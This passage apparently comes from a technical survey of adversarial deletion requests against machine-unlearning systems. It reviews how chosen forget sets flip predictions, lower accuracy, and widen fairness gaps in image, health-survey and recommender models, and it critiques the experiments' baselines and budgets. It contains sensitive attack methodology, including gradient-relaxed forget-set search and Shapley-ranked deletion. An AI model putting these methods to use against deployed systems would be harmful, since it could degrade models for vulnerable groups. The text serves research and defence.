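In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about neural networks trained on CIFAR-10. They define a test image's data support as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes the network misclassify that image, on average over repeated training runs.

They made their estimate by retraining rather than by taking a derivative at one trained model. They trained a very large number of networks, each on a random half of the training images, and recorded each network's margin on the test image. The margin is positive when the correct class has the highest score and negative when it doesn't. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from which training images were present. Each training image's coefficient estimates how much its presence helps the network classify the test image correctly.

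The images with the largest coefficients are the best candidates for deletion. Ilyas and colleagues removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, retrained the model each time, and interpolated to find the number at which the average margin falls to zero. They added 20% to that number to be safe.

For about half of 300 randomly chosen test images, the estimated set contained at most 250 of the 50,000 training images (0.5%). For a fifth of the 300, it contained fewer than 40. Ilyas and colleagues retrained several networks without each estimated set and confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the test images. Each confirmed count is an upper limit on the true data support, since a smaller set might also work. Because the test images were chosen at random, the network may have misclassified a few of them before any deletion.

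The number of deletions needed depends on how well the attacker chooses which examples to delete. Ilyas and colleagues ran the same procedure with other rankings, including influence scores and similarity as measured by a pretrained network. The best of these required more than 600 deletions per image to cause errors on a fifth of the test images, at least 15 times as many as the regression coefficients required.

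Adding up the coefficients worked surprisingly well, since sums can be badly wrong when points hide or strengthen one another's effects. Across sets of 10 to 1,280 images, the predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96. This may be partly because each coefficient is an average over networks trained without half of the data, so it already reflects an image's effect when many similar images are missing. But the correlation pools many images, set sizes and selection methods, and Ilyas and colleagues do not expect the fit to hold for every possible subset.

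Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) report in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* that the most accurate attribution methods require training up to 300,000 models. They propose using a pretrained network to find the training images most similar to the target image, which takes much less compute. An attacker who had trained 300,000 models could reuse them for every target image, but few attackers could train that many.

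### Newer rankings

Researchers have since looked for rankings that approach this accuracy with less retraining. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues drop the assumption that training has reached a minimum. They estimate how giving a point less weight would have changed the course of training. To do so, they divide the run into three stages and average the gradients and curvature over six saved copies of the network. This takes about six times as much computation as an influence score that approximates the curvature in the same way.

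They tested it on 100 correctly classified test inputs per task, removing the top-ranked training points for each input and retraining. Removing points by their ranking caused more misclassifications than using older rankings on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and on RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The advantage was larger when the developer had trained the network in two stages on different data, a process that ordinary influence scores can't represent. An attacker needs saved copies of the model from the developer's training run, or a substitute model trained in the same way, to use the method.

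Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, rank sets of training points by how much more uncertain the model would be about the test input without them. Their uncertainty estimate does not depend on the training labels. They deleted only training points from the test input's own class, retrained the model from scratch, and counted how many previously correct inputs it misclassified. On Fashion-MNIST, their rankings caused substantially more errors than the alternatives at every number of deletions tested. On CIFAR-10, an older method called TRAK caused nearly as many errors as theirs. On RTE, a modern form of influence function tended to cause the most errors when few points were deleted.

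So no ranking is best for every model and budget. The test also inflates the absolute rates, because once an input becomes an error at one set size, Tailor and colleagues stop testing it and count it as an error at all larger sizes. A flip caused by chance in one training run then stays in the total. This affects every ranking, including random deletion, so comparisons between rankings are more reliable than the absolute rates.

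Removing only the few training examples that most strongly support a prediction may not be enough to change it, because ordinary members of the class also support it. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) reports removing the strongest supporters of 39 CIFAR-10 test images and retraining the network six times. The network's average confidence fell, but the remaining images in the class still gave the predictions general support.

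### Searching for a forget set by gradient descent

The studies so far measured how fragile predictions are. In *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023) instead designed an attack on an unlearning system. In their static attack, the attacker submits all the deletion requests at once.

Each training point p that the attacker can ask to have deleted gets a variable ωₚ, equal to 1 if they request its deletion and 0 if not. The attacker tries to choose these values so that the updated model puts a test input in the class they want. Zhao and colleagues measure progress with a loss from earlier work on altered inputs. It is positive while another class scores higher than the wanted one and falls to zero when no other class does.

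Like the influence score, the method allows fractions, so each ωₚ can take any value between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues then pass it through an S-shaped function:

**s(ω) = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ(2ω − 1))).**

The constant φ sets how steep the curve is. With φ = 10, a variable of 0.5 counts as half a deletion, 0.6 counts as 0.88 and 0.9 counts as almost exactly 1. The curve pushes values toward 0 or 1, so the simulated request resembles a real one, in which every record is either kept or deleted.

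The attacker also needs to predict the updated model without running the unlearning method for every trial request. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with second-order unlearning, a form of influence unlearning. For complete deletions, the simulated update is

**θᵤ = θ̂ + H⁻¹ Σ s(ωₚ)∇ℓₚ(θ̂),**

where the sum runs over the points the attacker can remove, and θ̂, H and ∇ℓₚ mean the same as in the influence score. The update adds up the parameter shifts that the influence score predicts for each point, weighted by how far the attacker has "deleted" it.

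Every part of this calculation is now smooth, so the attacker can use gradient descent. Writing L for the attack loss, the chain rule gives the slope for one variable:

**∂L/∂ωₚ = 2φ s(ωₚ)(1 − s(ωₚ)) · ∇L(θᵤ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₚ(θ̂).**

The attacker changes each ωₚ a little in the direction that lowers L, recalculates θᵤ and repeats. At the end, they request deletion of every point with ωₚ of at least 0.5.

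If all the variables start at the same value, the first step ranks the points much as influence scores would. Later steps improve that ranking by measuring the slope of L at the updated parameters. But H and the gradients of the training points stay fixed at their original values, so the simulated effect of a set is still the sum of its members' separate effects, and the search doesn't account for masking or amplification among the training points. The simulation is therefore only an estimate if the developer retrains, but the omission doesn't matter if the developer uses second-order unlearning, because that update leaves out the same interactions.

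The steep curve can also leave the search stuck with a poor choice. With φ = 10, the factor in front of the slope is 5 when ω = 0.5 but less than 0.01 when ω = 0.9, so a point's ω hardly changes once it is close to 0 or 1.

The objective also doesn't limit the number of deletions. The loss is zero once the wanted class has the highest score, so the objective doesn't favor reaching that result with fewer deletions. *Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same relaxation, letting 0-or-1 variables take values in between, in a related search for worst-case forget sets, but it requires the variables to add up to a fixed number m. A similar constraint would let an attacker compare the damage from 50 deletions with that from 500.

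An attacker must run a new search for each new target. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* criticises existing attacks for this kind of inflexibility and for being inefficient when preparing many requests.

### Success against five unlearning methods

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on Diabetes, a dataset of 70,692 health survey responses. They compared it with random search, which requests the deletion of randomly selected training points. An attempt succeeded if the updated model put the test input in the class the attacker had chosen. Each figure is the average success rate over ten runs.

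| Unlearning method | Diabetes: random | Diabetes: chosen | CIFAR-10: random | CIFAR-10: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Second-order | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Unrolling SGD | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Amnesiac | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| SISA | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

The first four methods are approximate. First-order unlearning shifts the weights along the gradients of the deleted points and ignores curvature. Unrolling SGD and amnesiac unlearning are meant to undo the training steps that involved the deleted data. Only SISA is exact, so its row is the best evidence of the effect of removing the data alone. Under SISA on CIFAR-10, the chosen requests succeeded about five times as often as random ones.

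These rates are hard to compare with the counts from *Datamodels* because the main text of Zhao and colleagues' paper gives no deletion budget for them, leaving the parameter settings to a supplement. A success rate of 0.80 would be alarming if it took 40 deletions, but not if it took 4,000. The main text also omits the number of attempts in each run and the share of the training data the attacker could delete.

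It also doesn't report the model's overall accuracy before and after the attack, so a reader can't tell whether the model makes one chosen mistake or has become bad at everything. The difference matters because a developer would probably notice a general collapse and restore the old model. The counts in *Datamodels* are easier to interpret, because removing 250 of 50,000 images is unlikely to change a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy much, even if someone chose them carefully.

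Random search is also a weak baseline, because random points come mostly from other classes and have little to do with the test input. A better baseline would be to delete the training examples most similar to the target, as Singla and colleagues' low-compute ranking would suggest.

### Why does random search do so well under SISA?

Under SISA, random deletion requests succeeded 47% of the time on the Diabetes dataset, compared with 4% to 8% under the other methods. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference in the main text, but the most likely cause is the randomness of retraining.

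An approximate method corrects the existing weights. A random forget set produces a small correction in no particular direction, so most predictions don't change. SISA instead discards every model whose shard held a deleted point and trains a new one. With 20 shards and 50 random deletions, about 92% of the shards would lose at least one point. Almost every model would then be new, so an input near the decision boundary could change class even if the deleted points were unrelated to it.

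The number of classes would explain why CIFAR-10 shows much less of this. Researchers normally use this version of the diabetes survey with two labels, so any wrong prediction is the one the attacker wanted. In CIFAR-10, a prediction that changes by chance could move to any of nine wrong classes.

The developer could test this explanation by retraining all the shards on the full data with new random seeds and counting how often the test inputs change class. If that happened nearly half the time on Diabetes, random deletion would have had no effect, and the attack's 74% would include many changes that the choice of points did not cause. In the published figures, choosing which points to delete, rather than deleting at random, raises the rate under SISA by 27 percentage points on Diabetes and 54 on CIFAR-10.

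### Attacking a class

Deletions can also target a whole class. Zhao and colleagues tested this by deleting 1% to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data and 5% to 25% of the Diabetes data, all from the class under attack. In both datasets, the attack succeeded more often as the share grew. Deleting points chosen by the gradient search did much more harm than deleting random points from the same class, and randomly deleting a small share had little effect.

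This comparison is fairer than the one in the main table because both attackers delete from the right class and use the same budget. It supports the claim that the search finds points that matter within that class, not just the class itself.

The deletion budgets are large, however. If the percentages refer to the whole training set, 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images and 5% is 2,500, which is half of a class. In the survey, with two classes of equal size, 25% would also be half of a class. Half of the CIFAR-10 images in *Datamodels* needed no more than 250 deletions each, but those deletions were chosen separately for each image. An attack on a whole class has to make one forget set work for many inputs, so it should need more deletions.

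### Attacking a group of similar inputs

An attacker may want errors on a whole group, such as patients who resemble one another. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a forget set that caused an error on one test input also caused errors on the test points most similar to it, judged by the last layer of the network. For groups of 50, the success rate stayed at 1.00 on Diabetes with unrolling SGD and fell only to 0.85 on CIFAR-10 with amnesiac unlearning.

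This suggests that one set of deletions can damage a whole subpopulation, but the damage may not be specific to that group. When Zhao and colleagues tested the same deletions on randomly selected groups of test points, the model did badly on those too. They describe the attack as weaker on the random groups but still impressive. On Diabetes, the plotted rates for these groups appear to be around 0.8 or higher.

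If so, the attack had damaged the model far beyond the group, because a model that misclassifies most of a random selection of people must have lost much of its overall accuracy. In the hospital example, by contrast, the minority's patients suffer while average accuracy barely moves. To show an attack on a subpopulation, an experiment has to report high error inside the group and nearly unchanged error outside it.

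### When similar records protect a prediction

A prediction should be harder to flip if many training examples support it, because the attacker has to remove more of them. Zhao and colleagues tested this by dividing each class into clusters of similar points. They kept 10% or 50% of the points in each cluster, trained a model, and then deleted two to ten points per cluster. The attack succeeded more often when they had kept only 10%, and chosen deletions again did more harm than random ones.

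The result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' explanation that redundant data offer protection, but the experiment changes both a cluster's redundancy and the share of its data that is deleted. If a cluster of 100 points were thinned to 10, ten deletions would empty it, but if it were thinned to 50, they would remove only a fifth. In the model of memorised subpopulations, a group's error rises only when its last example is deleted, so the effect would depend on the number of examples left after deletion.

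### Attacking a model the attacker can't see

All the results so far assume an attacker who knows the model. Zhao and colleagues also tested attacks prepared on a substitute network and submitted against a different one. The goal was easier because any wrong class counted as a success. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Substitute network | Against ResNet-18 | Against VGG-16 | Against MobileNetV2 |
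|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Requests prepared on a different network from the developer's still succeeded in 68% to 100% of attempts. Not knowing the unlearning method mattered even less. On the Diabetes dataset, with a chosen target class, requests prepared for one of three approximate methods succeeded in 88% to 100% of attempts when the developer used another.

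Zhao and colleagues attribute this to different networks learning similar decision boundaries when they are trained on the same data and updated with the same deletions. That is plausible, but broad damage would also transfer well. If a forget set removes a large part of what any network needs to recognise a class, it hardly matters which network the attacker used to find it. The published transfer tables include neither a random baseline nor a deletion budget, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

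The attacker in these tests also knew more than the term "black-box" might suggest. They lacked the model, but they needed at least some of the training data to name real training points and estimate the effect of removing them. An outsider without that data would have to build the substitute from similar data and hope that the points they chose with it had counterparts in the real training set. The transfer tests between unlearning methods also left out SISA, so they don't show whether requests designed for an approximate update would still work against a developer who retrains.

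## How far can chosen deletions lower overall accuracy?

Flipping one prediction can take only a few dozen deletions, because the attacker only has to remove the examples that support it. Lowering overall accuracy means causing errors on many inputs, and different groups of inputs depend on different training examples, so the attacker has to decide how to divide a limited number of deletions among those groups. Cianfarani and Cohen solve this problem exactly for their model of memorised subpopulations, then test an approximate solution on an image classifier.

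### Choosing groups is a packing problem

In that model, a subpopulation's error rises only when it loses its last training example. Subpopulation i makes up a share pᵢ of the population and has nᵢ identical training examples, where nᵢ is random with mean pᵢN and N is the expected size of the training set. A forget set adds pᵢ/2 to the overall error for each subpopulation it removes completely.

The attacker's task is then a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of fixed capacity. Each subpopulation is an item with weight nᵢ and value pᵢ/2, and the deletion budget k is the capacity.

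Suppose three groups make up 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the population and have 40, 6 and 5 copies in the training set. The best attack depends on the budget.

| Deletion budget | Groups to remove completely | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | none | 0 |
| 5 | the group of 5 | 0.05 |
| 6–10 | the group of 6 | 0.10 |
| 11–39 | the groups of 5 and 6 | 0.15 |
| 40–44 | the group of 40 | 0.35 |
| 45 | the groups of 40 and 5 | 0.40 |
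| 46–50 | the groups of 40 and 6 | 0.45 |
| 51 | all three | 0.50 |

With a budget of 10, the attacker can remove either small group but not both, so the best choice lowers overall accuracy by 0.10. An eleventh deletion increases the drop to 0.15, and the next 28 have no further effect. Random deletion does almost no harm at these budgets. Ten random deletions out of 51 remove the whole group of 5 about once in 9,300 attempts, and the whole group of 6 about once in 86,000.

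Starting with the group that has the most damage per deletion, pᵢ/(2nᵢ), works for budgets of 10 and 11 but not for a budget of 40. With 40 deletions, this method removes the two small groups first and uses the other 29 on the large group, which is too few to remove it. That adds 0.15 to the error, while removing the large group alone would add 0.35.

By this ratio, if every nᵢ equalled its average of pᵢN, the error added per deletion would be at most 1/(2N), and deleting a share α of the data could add no more than α/2 to the error. Deleting 1% of the data would then lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point. To do more damage, an attacker has to find groups with fewer training examples than their share of the population would suggest. In the example, the group that makes up 20% of the population has only 6 of the 51 training examples, when about ten would be proportionate.

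Cianfarani and Cohen turn to approximate attacks because the knapsack problem is intractable in the worst case. This is less of an obstacle here because the weights are whole numbers of training examples, so a standard algorithm can solve the problem in roughly m × k steps for m groups. The bigger obstacle is that real data do not come sorted into groups whose members all support one another equally.

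### What the attacker knows, and when

The exact solution requires the attacker to know every nᵢ. Cianfarani and Cohen call an attacker who can use the whole training set a collective requester, since people would have to pool their information to know all of it. An individual requester represents people who can't pool information, such as participants in a medical study who don't know one another. Each person applies the same scoring rule to their own record and the models they have seen, and the person with the highest score requests deletion first. The definition forbids ties because otherwise the attacker could give everyone the same score and then break the tie using knowledge of the full dataset.

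An adaptive attacker can choose each deletion after seeing the model that results from earlier ones, while a nonadaptive requester sees only the original model and must fix the whole order of deletions at the start. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) gives an ordinary reason for adaptive requests, which is that people may ask for their data to be deleted because they dislike what a published model reveals about them.

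The toy problem with two equally common subpopulations and a budget of N/2 shows what a collective requester gains. For large N, each group has about a 50% chance of being small enough to remove, which gives four equally likely cases. The budget almost never covers both groups, and the individual requester must commit to one, say the first.

| Groups with at most N/2 copies | Probability | Error added by collective requester | Error added by individual requester |
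|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only the first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only the second | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 3/16 | 1/8 |

The ratio of the averages, which Cianfarani and Cohen call the collectivity gap, is 3/2. It stays the same if both requesters are adaptive. Each deletion from the first group brings that group closer to being empty, so an individual requester never gains by switching to the other group halfway through.

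Other budgets give larger ratios. If each group is small enough for the budget with probability q, the individual requester succeeds with probability q and the collective requester with probability 1 − (1 − q)², so the ratio is 2 − q. The ratio approaches 2 as the budget shrinks, but both requesters then nearly always fail. Knowing the data can therefore give a large relative advantage even when the expected damage is tiny.

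Cianfarani and Cohen prove that under plain retraining, an optimal collective requester gains nothing by adapting, since it can work out the best forget set in advance. An individual requester can gain something, because a drop in accuracy after an update shows that a group has gone, and the number of deletions it took shows how large the group was. Suppose two groups each average about 20 copies, a third averages 9, and the budget is 40 deletions. If removing the first large group takes 15 deletions, the remaining 25 will probably cover the other large one. If it takes 25, the requester should use the remaining 15 on the small group. In a case much like this, Cianfarani and Cohen found that the best adaptive plan of this kind did 6.4% more expected damage than the best fixed order. They found it by searching a grid of possible settings, so other settings may give a larger gain.

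### Sharing the credit among similar points

An attacker with real images or patient records has no list of subpopulations to choose from, so they need a score for each point. Masking rules out using the accuracy lost when only that point is deleted. The Shapley value avoids this problem by measuring how much a point contributes to many smaller training sets as well as the full one.

Let h(S) be the accuracy of a model trained on the set S, and let n be the number of training points. The Shapley value of point j is

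**φⱼ = (1/n) Σ [h(S ∪ {j}) − h(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),**

where the sum runs over every set S of training points that doesn't contain j, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. An equivalent calculation is to put all the points in random order, add them to the training set one at a time, and record how much accuracy changes when j arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

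Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed this measure as a fair basis for paying people for their data. To test whether it identifies important data, they trained models to predict cancer from the records of 1,000 patients, removed patients in order of value and retrained after each removal. Removing the most valuable patients first made the predictions worse, while removing the least valuable first improved them. An attacker can use the same ranking to choose whom to recruit for deletion requests.

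In the subpopulation model, each of the nᵢ copies in a group has a Shapley value of pᵢ/(2nᵢ). When the points arrive in random order, the first copy from the group raises accuracy by pᵢ/2, later copies add nothing, and each copy is equally likely to come first. This value equals the damage per deletion, so ranking by Shapley value is the same as using the knapsack shortcut and can fail in the same way.

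Ties in Shapley value can also weaken an attack. Cianfarani and Cohen give an example in which the attacker can delete only one training copy. One group makes up a third of the population and has one copy, while the other makes up two thirds and has two. All three copies have a Shapley value of 1/6, but only deleting the first group's copy does any damage. An attacker who breaks the tie at random picks that copy one time in three, so the expected damage is 1/18 instead of 1/6.

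Exact Shapley values are far too slow to compute for most models, because the number of possible training sets doubles with every extra point. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) gives an exact method for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input according to the closest training examples. If all neighbours count equally, computing the values for N training points takes time proportional to N log N, about as long as sorting them.

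Cianfarani and Cohen used this shortcut for their neural network. They took the network's internal representation of each picture just before its final layer, built a classifier based on the ten nearest pictures in that representation, and calculated exact Shapley values for that classifier. The classifier was about as accurate as the network, which makes it a reasonable substitute, although two models with similar accuracy can depend on different training pictures.

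### Removing 9,000 of 25,000 pictures

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Cianfarani and Cohen deleted pictures in nine batches of 1,000, retrained from scratch after each batch and averaged the results over four trials. Accuracy fell from about 88% to 83.2% when they deleted pictures at random, 81.6% when they followed a Shapley ranking computed once, and 62.7% when they recomputed the ranking along the way.

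Cianfarani and Cohen had expected the single ranking to do more damage, based on earlier work on valuing data, and they blame the nearest-neighbour approximation for the shortfall. They suggest that recomputing helps so much because the Shapley value measures importance for accuracy, and they also used accuracy to judge the attack.

Redundancy may be another reason. If there are 100 equally common groups with two training copies each, all 200 copies have the same Shapley value, so ranking them once is no better than choosing at random. Twenty deletions then remove both copies of about one group on average, which adds half a percentage point to the error. If the values are recomputed after each deletion, deleting one copy doubles its partner's value, so the partner is deleted next. The same 20 deletions then remove ten whole groups and add five points.

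The example also shows why the experiment is consistent with the theorem that adaptivity doesn't help an optimal collective requester. An attacker who knew the groups could name the same ten pairs at the start and do just as much damage. The theorem compares the best possible attackers, but a single Shapley ranking is only a rule of thumb, and an attacker who recomputes it finds a better forget set.

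An attacker with a copy of the training data can recompute the values without the developer's updated models. They can delete pictures from their copy, retrain their own network, rank the remaining pictures and repeat, then submit all 9,000 requests at once. Handling requests in batches would therefore do little to stop this attack, although it would limit an attacker who has to learn from each published update.

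The requester without the training data did less harm than random deletion, but ranked the pictures using only one separate set of 25,000. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, average a point's value over many datasets drawn from the same population, which should give a less noisy ranking. With that ranking, a requester without the training data might do more harm than random deletion, but the experiment did not test this.

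### How impressive is a fall to 62.7%?

The attack deleted 36% of the training data. That is normal in research on valuing data, where experiments like those in *CS-Shapley* (2022) plot the effect of removing up to half of the training set. But it is a very large share for an attacker, who would need 360,000 successful requests to delete 36% of a million records.

The losses after the first batch of 1,000 deletions, or 4% of the data, are more relevant to a realistic attack. Cianfarani and Cohen plot these losses but give figures in the text only for the end of the run. The final 20-point gap between recomputed and random deletion is weak evidence of the gap at 4%, because damage from chosen deletions doesn't necessarily grow evenly. In the subpopulation model, the damage comes in steps, and with redundant data the first step may come late.

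A much cruder attack, deleting whole classes, might lower accuracy about as much as the recomputed ranking. The training set has roughly 2,500 pictures in each of its ten classes, so 7,500 requests would delete three classes. The retrained network would have no examples of those classes and would almost never predict them, which would limit its overall accuracy to about 70%. If it kept its original accuracy of 88% on the other seven classes, its overall accuracy would be about 62%. That is slightly below the result of the recomputed attack and would take 1,500 fewer deletions.

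Although this is a calculation rather than an experiment, deleting whole classes would be a useful baseline alongside random deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen do not report how many pictures were deleted from each class. If recomputing the values caused the attack to empty a few classes, its success would be little evidence that it can find subtle weaknesses. A developer would also easily notice that a class had disappeared.

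The developer in the experiment takes no countermeasures. Cianfarani and Cohen point out that a real one might replace the deleted data with new examples from the same population. This would be easy for pictures of cars and frogs, but much harder for records of a rare disease. The damage from the same requests also changed when the researchers replaced retraining with two approximate unlearning methods, Relabel and SCRUB.

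In its comparison of other motives, the paper defines two requesters inconsistently, which matters for judging the effect of adaptivity. The loss requester is meant to remove the most confidently classified pictures first, so it should start with those that have the lowest loss. Its nonadaptive definition does this, but its adaptive definition starts with the highest loss. The same reversal occurs between the two definitions of the membership-inference requester, which is meant to remove the people whose presence in the training data is easiest to detect.

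The adaptive and non-adaptive versions of each requester gave nearly identical accuracy under retraining. If the code follows the written definitions, the two versions also delete in different orders, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from adaptivity. The difference in order may be only a mistake in the text. The Shapley requester doesn't have this problem, since both of its definitions remove the highest values first.

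### Deleting the examples that a network memorises

Cianfarani and Cohen assume that some predictions depend on a handful of memorised examples. Feldman and Zhang looked for such examples in real image datasets in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They measure how far a network has memorised a training example by taking the probability that it labels the example correctly after training on it and subtracting the probability that it does so after training without it. A value near 1 means that the rest of the data barely helped the network label that example.

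To estimate these values, they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. They also used the same networks to measure how each training example affected each test example. If each network had instead trained on half of the data, this measure of influence would have been close to a Shapley value for accuracy on that test example.

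On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation values of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6. Choosing by memorisation therefore added only 0.8 points. One reason is probably that networks also memorise mislabelled pictures and meaningless outliers, and an attacker wastes requests by deleting those.

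Feldman and Zhang got a much stronger effect by choosing memorised examples that also helped the network classify particular test pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training pictures in 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training picture strongly influenced how the network classified a test picture of the same class. Removing all the training pictures in those pairs, at most 2% of the data, reduced accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%.

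Almost all of that loss came from the 888 test pictures in the pairs. Accuracy on them fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. For 774 of these test pictures, only one training picture had such a large influence. Real networks therefore seem to have something like subpopulations with a single training example.

The experiment had no random control, but another result from the same paper allows a rough comparison. Networks trained on a random 70% of CIFAR-100 were 72.3% accurate, so removing 15,000 random pictures lowered accuracy by about 3.8 points. Proportionally, removing 1,015 would lower it by about a quarter of a point, and probably less, because the first deletions usually matter least. The chosen pictures did around ten times as much damage as random ones would have, with a deletion budget far smaller than the 36% in Cianfarani and Cohen's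 experiment.

An attacker should expect a smaller effect on new inputs than Feldman and Zhang measured, because they chose the deletions using the same test pictures on which they measured the damage. Another reason is that nearly all the strongest pairs of training and test pictures were near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs, which is an accident of how people collected the data. Fewer than a fifth of the pairs were that strong, and most of the rest were separate pictures that looked alike. To predict the damage to a deployed model, researchers would have to choose the deletions using one set of test pictures and measure accuracy on another.

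Finding the examples for CIFAR-100 required training 4,000 networks. An attacker might be able to do this without knowing the architecture of the developer's model, since networks with different architectures memorised many of the same examples.

A faster method missed most memorised examples, which may help explain the weak Shapley result. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all the data, kept its internal representation and retrained only the final layer on each random subset. This was 720 times as fast as retraining the whole network, but it found only 38 training examples with memorisation values above 0.25, compared with 18,099. The network has already placed a memorised picture close to others in its class before the final layer, so the picture looks redundant.

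Cianfarani and Cohen's nearest-neighbour classifier used the same kind of representation, so it may have given low values to rare pictures that the network needed in its training data. No one appears to have tested this directly, for example by ranking the same pictures with both methods and retraining without each method's top 1,000.

### Data strikes

In the image experiments, the attacker could delete any picture in the dataset, whereas people in a data strike can withdraw only their own data. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes against a film recommender on two MovieLens datasets, one with a million ratings from 6,040 users and the other with 20 million ratings. Strikers deleted their accounts but kept using the service as guests, so they saw films ranked by average rating instead of personal recommendations.

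The researchers measured surfaced hits, the share of a user's liked films that the recommender picks. If a user liked n of the test films, meaning they gave each at least four stars, the recommender picks the n films it predicts that user will like most. When trained on all the data, the recommender for the smaller dataset picked 77.4% of the liked films. Ranking films by average rating was only 1.4 percentage points worse, partly because people had liked most of the films they rated.

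A strike by a random 30% of users lowered the result to 76.7%, removing about half of the benefit of personalisation. Much of that loss came from the strikers getting worse recommendations because the service no longer had data on their preferences, rather than from damage to the model. To measure the effect of the missing training data, one has to look at the users who stayed.

| Loss of personalisation benefit after a 30% strike | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
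|---|---|---|
| All users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

On the larger dataset, the remaining users lost only 4.2% of the benefit after about 41,400 people deleted their data. A strike there would have needed 77% of users to hurt the rest as much as a 30% strike did on the smaller dataset. Vincent and colleagues think the larger dataset contains more people with similar tastes, whose data can replace the data of those who leave. This fits the subpopulation model, in which the attacker must also remove each extra copy of an example.

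Vincent and colleagues regard a 30% strike as realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28% to 35% of consumers had taken part in political consumption. Political consumption includes joining any boycott or choosing products for political reasons. Getting the same share of one company's users to delete their accounts in a single campaign would be much harder.

They also tested whether it matters who strikes, by having half the members of various groups leave. For each group, they compared the harm to the remaining users with the harm expected from random strikers who supplied the same number of ratings. Retired people did 0.52 times the expected harm and the most active tenth of users did 1.84 times, with the other groups in between. Choosing the most damaging group therefore less than doubled the harm. But these were ready-made groups, and a search for the most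 damaging combination of individual users might have found one that did more harm.

Later research on collective action, including *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), also considers people who change the data they produce instead of withdrawing it.

Strikes often did the most harm to remaining users who resembled the strikers, though the losses were small in absolute terms. When half of the women left, surfaced hits fell by 0.38% for the remaining women and by 0.09% for the remaining men. When half of the users under 18 left, the remaining users under 18 lost about nine times as much as older users.

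## Can deletions make a model less fair while its accuracy holds?

A saboteur could deliberately cause the uneven harm seen in the simulated strikes by choosing deletions that make a model worse for a group such as women or an ethnic minority while barely changing its overall accuracy. A developer who checks only overall accuracy after each update would miss the harm.

### Measuring unfairness

Most experiments on deletion use the same two measures of fairness. Both apply to a model that makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a student will pass a course, about people in two groups.

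Demographic parity requires the model to predict "yes" for the same share of each group, and the demographic parity gap is the difference between the two shares. This measure doesn't account for whether the predictions are right. If the correct answer is "yes" for 60% of one group and 40% of the other, a model that makes no mistakes has a gap of 0.20.

Equalised odds takes the true outcomes into account. It requires both groups to have the same true-positive rate (TPR), the share of actual positives that the model labels positive, and the same false-positive rate (FPR), the share of actual negatives that it labels positive. The equalised-odds gap is the average of the two differences:

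**gap = ½ (|TPR of A − TPR of B| + |FPR of A − FPR of B|).**

It runs from 0 to 1, and a model that makes no mistakes has a gap of 0 whatever the pass rates are.

Suppose a test set has 200 people from group A and 40 from group B, and some deletions lower group B's true-positive rate from 0.75 to 0.60.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives labelled correctly | 80 of 100 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
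| Negatives labelled correctly | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The equalised-odds gap rises from 0.025 to 0.10, but accuracy falls only from 79.6% to 78.3%, because the model gets three more people wrong. If it also got three more of group A's positives right, accuracy would return to 79.6% and the gap would rise to 0.115.

The fall in accuracy equals the fall in group B's true-positive rate multiplied by group B's positives as a share of the test set, which here is one in twelve. The smaller the group, the less its losses affect overall accuracy. Small groups are also harder to monitor. Even if group B's underlying true-positive rate were still 0.75, a new sample of 20 positives would contain 12 or fewer correct predictions about one time in ten. A developer who tracked the gap on a test set this small could easily attribute the change to chance.

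### Searching for deletions that widen the gap

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2021), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, attacked fairness by inserting malicious points into the training data. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining*, used deletion requests instead, against models that predict students' results. Their attacker looks for the forget set that maximises

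**L_fair(θᵤ) − λ · L_train(θᵤ),**

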